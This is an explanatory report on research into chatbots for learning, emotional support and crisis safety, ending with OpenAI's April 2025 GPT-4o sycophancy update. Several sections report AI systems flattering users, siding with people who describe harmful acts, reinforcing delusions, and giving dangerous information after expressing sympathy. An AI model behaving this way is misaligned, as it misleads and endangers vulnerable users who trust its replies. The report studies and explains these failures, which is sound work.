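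Gains also depended on students' earlier attainment. In Sierra Leone, a student who started one standard deviation above the average gained roughly 0.45 standard deviations, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. Google suspects that weak reading, unfamiliarity with computers and low motivation held some students back. In Noy and Zhang's writing trial, by contrast, ChatGPT helped the weakest writers most. A weak student has to understand a chatbot's explanation to learn from it, whereas a weak writer can hand in its text unchanged.

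All of this rests on a small number of good studies. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in schools covered by a Stanford review in November 2026, only 52 (about 3%) could test cause and effect, as Education Week reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. An earlier version of the review had found 20 among 800, according to L O L G O P (2026), in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, so the number of useful studies has more than doubled but their share has barely changed. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The trials above fit that pattern well and don't support the idea that access to ChatGPT by itself makes students learn more.

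### How often does a chatbot teach something wrong?

A wrong explanation from ChatGPT is a safety problem because students ask about things they don't understand, which makes errors hard for them to notice. A student who learns a faulty method may not find out until a teacher marks the exam.

ChatGPT's early error rates were high. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari had ChatGPT write worked solutions to use as hints in algebra and statistics, and these failed their quality checks on 32% of problems. They then had it solve each problem several times and kept the most common answer. Because correct solutions tend to agree while mistakes vary, this cut the failure rate to almost zero in algebra and 13% in statistics, where ChatGPT more often repeated the same mistake.

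In a trial with 274 people, those given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those given no help. The gains from hints written by human tutors were not reliably different from the gains from ChatGPT's. So even a model from 2023 could write useful hints if someone controlled their quality.

More recent accuracy figures depend heavily on the model. *EduGuard* (2026) tested a programming tutor built on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The tutor answered correctly 84% of the time and hallucinated, or made something up, 15% of the time. The leading models of 2026 are far better at school mathematics and programming than GPT-4o mini or the GPT-4 used in the Turkish experiment, but schools and software companies often choose small models because they are cheap.

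AI tutors can also work from material that a teacher has checked, as GPT Tutor did in Turkey. This protects students only on problems prepared in advance, so it suits a course with fixed exercises better than open-ended questions to ChatGPT. In the British trial, a person read every message before the student saw it, which is the strongest of the three safeguards and the most expensive.

Making chatbots more accurate won't solve the problem of copying. In the fraction experiments, every answer people were given was correct, and they still did worse afterwards. More accurate chatbots could even make copying more tempting, since students would get fewer wrong answers to put them off.

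### Have study modes been tested?

A study mode makes a general-purpose chatbot behave more like a tutor, giving questions and hints before answers. OpenAI and Google both introduced one in the summer of 2025. The Sierra Leone trial is a fairly good direct test of Google's version, Guided Learning. However, it tested the mode together with trained teachers and planned lessons, and Google describes the teachers' part as essential.

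No school trial of similar size and length appears to have tested ChatGPT's version, Study Mode, yet. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that a Stanford research group planned to analyse how schools use it. Such a study could show whether students choose the mode and what they ask, but measuring its effect on learning would require a comparison group.

The students in Turkey couldn't switch from the hint-only chatbot to the plain one, but anyone using Study Mode can turn it off and ask for the answer. A harder test would be whether students leave it on when they're alone at home with homework due the next morning.

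## Does talking to ChatGPT help people in distress?

People who tell a chatbot about their troubles often feel better straight afterwards. In two trials, people who talked to ChatGPT for three or four weeks ended up a little less depressed than people who got no help, though in one trial the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Chatbots seem to do less for loneliness. Few researchers have followed users for more than two months.

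### Why people confide in a chatbot

In 2023 anyone with a browser could talk to ChatGPT for free, within seconds and at any hour. Professional help is much harder to get. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that fewer than half of adults with a mental illness receive any treatment, even in rich countries, and that people wait more than three months on average for mental health services. Some can't afford care, and others feel too busy for it or want to deal with their problems alone.

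A purpose-built chatbot reduced students' anxiety more than group therapy did, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) notes that the gains over 12 weeks were modest. In the PsyPost article, Israeli psychologist Anat Shoshani says the chatbot likely did better because anxiety often gets worse late at night or just before a difficult conversation, when no therapist is available.

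People may also disclose more to a machine than to a person. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer expressed more sadness and worried less about being judged than those who believed a human operator was involved. ELIZA's users may have wanted to be alone with it because they, too, worried less about being judged, although conversations with a program aren't necessarily confidential.

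### Do people prefer ChatGPT's answers to a doctor's?

Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked health professionals to compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to questions that patients had posted on a public online forum. The professionals usually preferred ChatGPT's replies, and rated them higher for quality and empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result. The chatbot's replies contained more validation, more encouragement to follow up and more praise for seeking help, and they seemed less hurried.

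The raters in these studies read answers to other people's questions, so they couldn't see whether a patient took the right medicine, saw a doctor in time or felt calmer a week later. Their ratings also depended on who they thought had written the reply. In the repeat study, people gave the highest empathy scores to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a doctor.

Doctors did better in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which used real questions about medication. ChatGPT's typical answer was 186 words long, against 77 for a doctor's, and the evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer as a chatbot's. Hiding who wrote each answer may therefore do little to stop raters from favouring either doctors or ChatGPT.

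Studies of emotional support have a similar problem. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people who read language models' replies about verbal harassment felt better able to cope than people who read experts' replies. The difference was 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than the effect of most treatments, but the researchers measured it right after people read the replies.

A reply can also please someone by telling them they are right. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots tended to side with users who asked for personal advice, even when the users described harmful or illegal behaviour, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026). A friend's advice to apologise might help such a user more, even if the user rated it lower.

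### Koko and Tessa

Two failures that made the news in 2023 are often put down to ChatGPT, but both involved other systems.

Koko is a free service where people ask other users for emotional support. On 6 January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that it had used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to support about 4,000 people. Some articles, including *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, wrongly identified the program as ChatGPT.

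People who replied to posts on Koko could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then edit it, send it or reject it. *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* reports that they had this option on 30,000 posts, used it about half the time and replied twice as fast when they did. Gizmodo, which interviewed Morris, puts the number of AI-assisted messages at 30,000, so the true number could be between about 15,000 and 30,000.

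Recipients rated the assisted messages well above those people had written alone, but gave lower ratings once they learned a machine had helped. "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty," Morris wrote, as quoted in Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. Koko stopped the test after a few days.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of proper consent. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, told Gizmodo that Koko had not adequately explained the experiment to people who had come for help. Morris replied that Koko had never paired people with GPT-3 without their knowledge. New Scientist updated its report, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023), after he clarified the details.

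Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, did more direct harm. It gave users a short course meant to prevent eating disorders. Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) reported that Tessa didn't use generative AI. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, told NPR (2023) that it could only choose from prewritten replies, because AI wasn't ready for these users.

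That was true of the version Fitzsimmons-Craft's team had tested, but in 2022 Cass, the company that supplied the software, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that in 2023 Tessa recommended weight loss, calorie counting and measuring body fat, which can make an eating disorder worse. Futurism reports that Tessa told users to cut up to 1,000 calories a day.

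NEDA at first dismissed an advocate's account of this advice, then saw the evidence and took Tessa down. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had made the change without consulting the charity. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said the contract covered the change. NEDA had announced in March that it would close its helpline, where staff and volunteers had answered people for two decades, the Houston Herald reports.

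The public used a different version of Tessa from the one researchers had tested. Any trial of ChatGPT has the same problem, since OpenAI changes the model far more often than Cass changed Tessa.

### The Therabot trial

In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot that runs on a language model. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

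Depression scores fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and by 2.63 in the waiting-list group, on the same 0-to-27 questionnaire as in the Woebot trial. More than two fifths of the Therabot group's improvement would therefore probably have happened anyway, leaving about 3.5 points attributable to Therabot. Four weeks later the gap was 3.7 points. Anxiety and worries about weight also improved more with Therabot, each by roughly 0.8 standard deviations at four weeks, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

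Only seven people dropped out, so the result is more trustworthy than Woebot's. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people given a new app may expect to improve.

The result doesn't carry over to ChatGPT. Therabot's developers spent more than 100,000 hours on it and trained its language model on mental health conversations selected by experts. Staff also read its messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something was wrong, 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply.

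Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in all, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. At that rate, the roughly 48 million emotional messages that people send ChatGPT each day would require nearly 50,000 interventions a day. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Heinz and colleagues warned that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

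### Trials of ChatGPT itself

Kuta and colleagues randomly assigned 147 adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment to three groups. Sixty were to talk to ChatGPT nine times over three weeks about whatever was bothering them, 44 were to use a therapy chatbot app called ChatMind, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. Compared with the questionnaire-only group, depression scores improved by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT and 2.67 points more with ChatMind.

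Neither chatbot reliably improved anxiety, general wellbeing or a second measure of depression, based on how much it interferes with daily life. More than a third of the participants never completed the final survey, and those who already liked AI were more likely to complete it. The researchers also hadn't originally planned to compare ChatGPT with no help.

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, ran a larger trial with 501 Mandarin-speaking adults who had at least mild symptoms. For 28 days they had ChatGPT, a counselling chatbot called Nancy, an electronic book or a place on a waiting list. Nancy's users improved by 2.13 points more than ChatGPT's users and by 2.95 points more than people on the waiting list. The gap between ChatGPT and the waiting list is therefore about

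2.95 − 2.13 = 0.82 points,

which could easily be chance. By the same reasoning, people with the book did almost three points worse than people who were merely waiting. That is hard to explain, and it makes all the comparisons in this trial a little less convincing.

| Trial | Chatbot | Comparison group | Advantage in depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 points |
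| Zhu and colleagues | Nancy | Waiting list | 2.95 points |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind | No help | 2.67 points |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Woebot | Electronic book | 2.53 points |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT | No help | 2.47 points |
| Zhu and colleagues | ChatGPT | Waiting list | about 0.8 points |

Kuta and colleagues put the smallest clinically meaningful change at about 3.3 points, and only Therabot's advantage exceeds this. ChatGPT comes last in the table, but the trials recruited different people, and Therabot's participants were ill enough to have more room to improve. In Zhu and colleagues' trial, users found ChatGPT about as empathic as Nancy but improved less with it, so a chatbot that seems to understand people doesn't necessarily help them more.

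In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most asked for advice about their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had asked for advice said they had followed it. Even among people who rated their problem as very serious, 62% said they had.

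The people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had discussed their hobbies, and right after the conversation they felt slightly worse. That could be because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. Since everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, we can't tell from it whether talking to one helps at all.

Reviews that pool many trials mostly cover tools built for mental health, and they disagree about anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* found an average improvement of 0.40 standard deviations in depression and almost none in anxiety (0.03). Among university students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found improvements of about 0.4 standard deviations in both, compared with little or no help. That advantage was not reliable when the comparison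 group also had a program to talk to. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a review of 32 trials that found short-term benefits but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials followed people for no more than eight weeks.

Trials may also understate what ChatGPT does for people who seek it out, because researchers assign participants to a chatbot whether or not they want one. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that this choice matters. It also found that talking to an AI made people more inclined to do so again, even if they hadn't chosen to the first time.

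### Does a chatbot make people less lonely?

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely right after each session. The relief may not last. Researchers at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to do one of three things every day for two weeks: text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9% and that the chatbot did no better than the journal.

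New students are unusually well placed to make friends, and a stranger they text might become one. Someone who is housebound or newly bereaved may have no such stranger to text. A chatbot can also be designed to encourage people to turn to each other. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial at several universities, loneliness fell faster over the semester among students who had a purpose-built wellbeing program than among those who didn't.

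### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or company so much that it harms a person's wellbeing, relationships or duties. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied it in a four-week trial with GPT-4o, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe in full. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned two things:

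- how they talked to it: by text, with a neutral and professional voice, or with a more expressive voice
- what they talked about: personal topics such as gratitude, impersonal topics such as the history of technology, or anything they liked

This made nine groups of about 109 people, with no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and people socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

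The random assignment does allow comparisons between the nine groups. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed. The differences were small, about 0.05 standard deviations for loneliness and no more than 0.15 for dependence. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but also slightly less dependent. Even an expressive voice therefore didn't make people more dependent than typing did, at least within a month.

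Even these comparisons are hard to interpret, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for the time each person spent with ChatGPT. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people using text. If the voice caused them to spend more time, the adjustment hides any harm or benefit from that extra time.

The finding that worries people most is that participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers allowed for how they had started. This is only a correlation, because nobody had assigned them to use it more. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Time with the chatbot might also have replaced time with friends. Consistent with this second explanation, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found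 that sustained AI companionship predicted less human contact and, through that, lower wellbeing.

The trial also lost most of its participants. Of the 2,539 people who joined, 981 finished (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). If those who became distressed or bored were more likely to leave, the results describe the people daily use suited best.

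Phang and colleagues also ran automatic classifiers over the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. The most emotional tenth showed such signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group, which is most at risk of emotional reliance.

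### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said it felt like losing a friend. Dai and colleagues studied the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT and found that users expressed an emotional tie to the program in at least 30% of that week's complaints.

OpenAI had earlier signs that changing a model could upset people. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Heavy users reported slightly more distress than others when its voice or personality changed. They were also slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority did.

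Some people who missed GPT-4o may have found its advice better without being emotionally reliant on it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts compared answers to people who had asked for advice online. They preferred language models' answers to the top-voted replies on Reddit, and GPT-4o did better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. But people who had come to depend on GPT-4o for comfort lost it because of a product decision, at a time they didn't choose.

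### Some help, or a reason to put off care?

People who favor using ChatGPT for emotional support compare it with the alternative, which is often no help at all. If it lowers depression scores by one or two points in people who would never have seen a therapist, that is worthwhile at almost no cost. Its ordinary advice also seems fairly safe. Using filters and later checks, Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages. It would have reached 22 of the 2,302 participants if the researchers hadn't blocked it. But these participants were members of the public with everyday problems, and the risks are much greater for users who are suicidal or delusional.

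Critics fear that a person who feels a little better after each conversation will put off seeing a doctor while the illness gets worse. A chatbot that tends to agree with people may also reinforce a depressed person's belief that nothing will help. The trials can't show how often either happens. Most stop within eight weeks, which is shorter than the average wait for treatment, so they don't cover the whole wait, when ChatGPT might be most useful.

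Whether ChatGPT helps depends largely on what it replaces. The evidence gives some support to using it for mild low mood when someone is waiting for treatment or would otherwise get no help, but not to using it instead of available treatment. The British Columbia trial also suggests that lonely people would do better to text another person than a chatbot.

### What Americans think

Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for support (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

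| Reason for using a chatbot | Hurt | Help | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 39% | 19% | 14% | 27% |
| Depression | 36% | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| Stress | 29% | 22% | 18% | 31% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots for emotional support, and also the most likely to think chatbots do harm. Among them, 49% said chatbots hurt lonely people and 23% said they help. Older people were more often unsure, and 46% of those 65 and over gave that answer when asked about depression. Asian Americans were the only ethnic group in which more people expected chatbots to help with loneliness than to hurt (37% to 25%).

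People's own accounts are less negative. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) surveyed 496 Americans, 60% of whom had talked to a chatbot. About three quarters of those users said it had made no difference to their loneliness, while 17% felt less lonely and 8% felt lonelier. The survey didn't distinguish users who had sought comfort from those who had asked for something else, such as a recipe.

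## What happens when a user is suicidal or delusional?

In tests, the newest chatbots almost never encourage suicide, and they reinforce delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. They still miss signs of danger when a user words a request as an ordinary task, and they become less reliable in long conversations. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who sent chatbots scripted messages and judged the replies, so it tells us more about what chatbots write than about how it affects users.

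### Rating a fictional patient in 2023

The earliest tests asked ChatGPT to assess the suicide risk of someone other than the user. Elyoseph and Levkovich (2023), in *Beyond human expertise*, gave it a description of a fictional patient and compared its ratings with those of mental health professionals. Four versions of the description varied whether the patient felt like a burden and whether she felt cut off from other people, because an established theory of suicide links both feelings to risk.

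In June and July 2023, the same two researchers tested newer versions of ChatGPT for *Suicide Risk Assessments Through the Eyes of ChatGPT-3.5 Versus ChatGPT-4* (Levkovich and Elyoseph, 2023). They entered each description three times per model and asked six questions, with answers from 1 (very slight) to 7 (very high). They compared the answers with ratings from 379 professionals in an earlier study. The table shows the average answers on how likely the patient was to attempt suicide.

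| Who rated her | Neither feeling | Cut off | A burden | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5, May version | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5, March version | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

GPT-4's risk ratings nearly matched the professionals', while GPT-3.5, the free version, rated the risk too low in every case. But both models rated the patient as less resilient than the professionals did.

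This is weak evidence about how ChatGPT would handle a real crisis. The only patient was fictional, so nobody can say whether the professionals were right about her. The researchers also asked about suicide directly, but a person in danger may never mention it, and needs a good reply more than an accurate score.

### Questions of graded risk

*Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) compared how three chatbots and a group of suicide experts rated the suitability of various replies to a suicidal person. A review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, gives the results on 24 scenarios, where a lower score means closer agreement with the experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. GPT-4o scored 45.7, about level with counsellors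 who had a master's degree, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, about level with untrained school staff. All three rated the replies as more suitable than the experts did.

McBain and others then wrote 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians sorted by how risky a direct answer would be. They asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times and collected 9,000 replies. The repetition matters because a chatbot's replies to the same question vary. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, asking once will probably miss it, but asking 100 times has an 87% chance of producing at least one.

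According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the failures came at intermediate levels of risk. One would expect this, because a chatbot should answer a question about national suicide statistics and refuse a request for suicide instructions, but many questions in between could come from a nurse, a worried parent or someone in danger.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reused the 30 questions on four models and had a language model judge whether each of 12,000 replies answered directly. Direct answers are easy to count, but the count doesn't show whether a chatbot that declined to answer offered any help.

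### Stigma and unsafe replies

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o and four versions of Meta's Llama model would express stigma or respond inappropriately, both of which therapists are supposed to avoid.

One was stigma. The researchers gave each model 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. They asked 14 questions about each, taken from an American social survey, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time, and the largest Llama model 75%. No model showed stigma towards people with ordinary troubles. The researchers acknowledge that a survey answer may not predict how a model treats a user with schizophrenia.

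The team also tested the models for unsafe replies. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two each for suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive symptoms. GPT-4o judged each reply by answering a narrow yes-or-no question about it, and two researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's own replies by hand. The team also gave the models instructions drawn from clinical guidelines, to give them their best chance.

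Every model responded appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models did best with mania and worst with delusions, where GPT-4o responded appropriately about 45% of the time. When a user claimed to be dead and wondered why everyone was acting normally, none of the models told them they were alive. In the suicide messages, the user mentioned a distressing event and then asked a factual question whose answer could be dangerous. The models replied appropriately about 80% of the time. When they failed, they expressed sympathy and then gave the information.

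Five therapy chatbots on the market did worse than GPT-4o. About half their replies were appropriate, and the lowest scorer, made for a counselling platform, got around 40%. Each chatbot gave ten replies, so the ranking could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests that a chatbot sold for therapy isn't necessarily safer than ChatGPT.

### Tests of 2026 models

The largest independent test so far comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants released since May 2024 and 157 invented users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Language models played the users, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

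The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and did more to connect users with human support. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Most of the remaining problems arose when a user asked for help with a task. Models wrote fiction about suicide even when the details suggested it was about the user, and some helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). The suicide messages of 2025 likewise expressed distress in one sentence and made an ordinary-looking request in the next.

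Two months later Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released a test called DistressBench. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) puts the failures at about 35% of test conversations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its headline is misleading, because the 35% refers to conversations, not chatbots. According to Voss, failures were most pronounced in conversations with several exchanges, where models offered empathy instead of a referral.

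These results conflict less than they seem to, because a model can stop encouraging suicide and still omit a helpline. ChatGPT and similar apps may also show a crisis banner outside the model's reply, which a test that scores only the reply would not count.

Safeguards for teenagers have also had poor reviews. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media gave the product that rating in October 2026 after it failed in five areas. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the system for warning parents had not worked.

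### How the safeguards work

ChatGPT has several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes most of them, and the company has since added more.

- Trained replies: since early 2023 OpenAI has trained its models to refuse instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the person's feelings and steer them towards help.
- Crisis lines: ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and a directory of helplines elsewhere.
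- Classifiers: separate programs check replies and block those that break the rules, with stricter settings for minors.
- Routing: OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that sensitive conversations would go to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying.
- Human review: a small team looks at conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and may contact the police.
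- Alerts to other people: parents can receive safety notifications about a teenager's account, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature for adults, who could name a trusted contact.

In August 2025 OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing respect for users' privacy. This meant that a suicidal adult was relying on the software, and no one at OpenAI would call for help.

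Each layer can fail. OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers had missed some replies because they rated the content as less severe than it was. As with AI detectors, a lower threshold would catch more of these replies but also block more harmless ones, such as replies about a novelist's scene or a bereaved person's memories. The layers also back each other up less than their number suggests. Transluce found that, apart from the crisis banners, models were generally no safer in the consumer apps than through the bare interface that software developers use.

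A user in danger can also sound excited. In an example from OpenAI, a user who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as playful and respond with curiosity, which could reinforce the idea.

### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade. It did not explain in detail why this happens. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards "after many messages over a long period of time."

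This may happen partly because a language model chooses each token on the basis of the whole conversation so far. A suicidal message makes up most of the text in a short exchange, but after 300 messages it may be a small part, among pages of fiction, philosophy or affectionate chat. A model also tends to continue in the manner of its earlier replies, so a chatbot that has spent a week agreeing with someone will tend to keep agreeing.

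In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of real chat from 18 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. The models wrote the next reply to each of the user's messages. The researchers then repeated the test with earlier messages from the same conversation added. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time without the added messages and 41.1% of the time with 350 of them.

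Copying the bad behaviour in earlier replies doesn't fully explain why models behave worse in longer conversations. After the researchers allowed for copying, 100 extra messages still raised delusional content by about four percentage points and made a model about four points less likely to discourage harm.

But a conversation's length alone doesn't necessarily make a chatbot's replies worse. In the 2025 study with the ten crisis messages, models did slightly better when the messages followed part of a real therapy session, likely because the models had a professional's replies to imitate rather than flattering ones.

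Starting a new chat raises a different problem because the model may have no access to what the user said the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how, in rare, high-risk cases, another model writes a short factual note about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use in later chats for a limited time. OpenAI reports that safe replies in difficult tests of suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations, and by 39% across separate ones on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model.

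The post doesn't include the rates before or after. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe replies rose by half, that share was at most two thirds before, because it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI put its models' reliability in long conversations at over 95% in October 2025, so the two figures must come from different tests, and the 2026 test may have been harder.

### How agreement can feed a delusion

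Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that doesn't change in the face of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is broader and can also include hallucinations and disorganised thought. A sycophantic chatbot is particularly dangerous for someone developing a delusion, because it agrees with them when they need a reality check.

Suppose a user wonders whether a pattern in prime numbers is a hidden message. The chatbot calls the idea fascinating and restates it more impressively. The user takes that as outside confirmation and returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also develops. The user has become more certain without learning anything about prime numbers.

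Probability shows how fast this can go, even for someone who reasons carefully. When people hear agreement, they should update the odds that their idea is true:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false).

Suppose the user initially gives the idea a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds. After seven agreements they are 128 to 99, a probability of 56%, and after ten the probability is 91%. The mistake is assuming that the chatbot is more likely to agree with true ideas. If it agrees whether or not an idea is true, each agreement leaves the odds unchanged, and no amount of agreement should change anyone's mind.

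Real delusions don't develop according to a formula, and isolation or lack of sleep can contribute as much as argument. Still, people are used to friends who sometimes disagree with them, so they may well give too much weight to a chatbot's praise.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

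OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 2 points on the main signal but loses by 3 points on user approval. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest reply comes out ahead:

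0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.

If the two count equally, the flattering reply wins by half a point:

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5.

Training then pushes the model towards flattery, though nobody asked for it and users' tastes haven't changed.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the update's sycophancy. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But users' approval had helped to cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor way to detect it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, so it relied on the positive results and launched the update. It later called that decision wrong and said it would treat sycophancy as a reason to hold back a launch.

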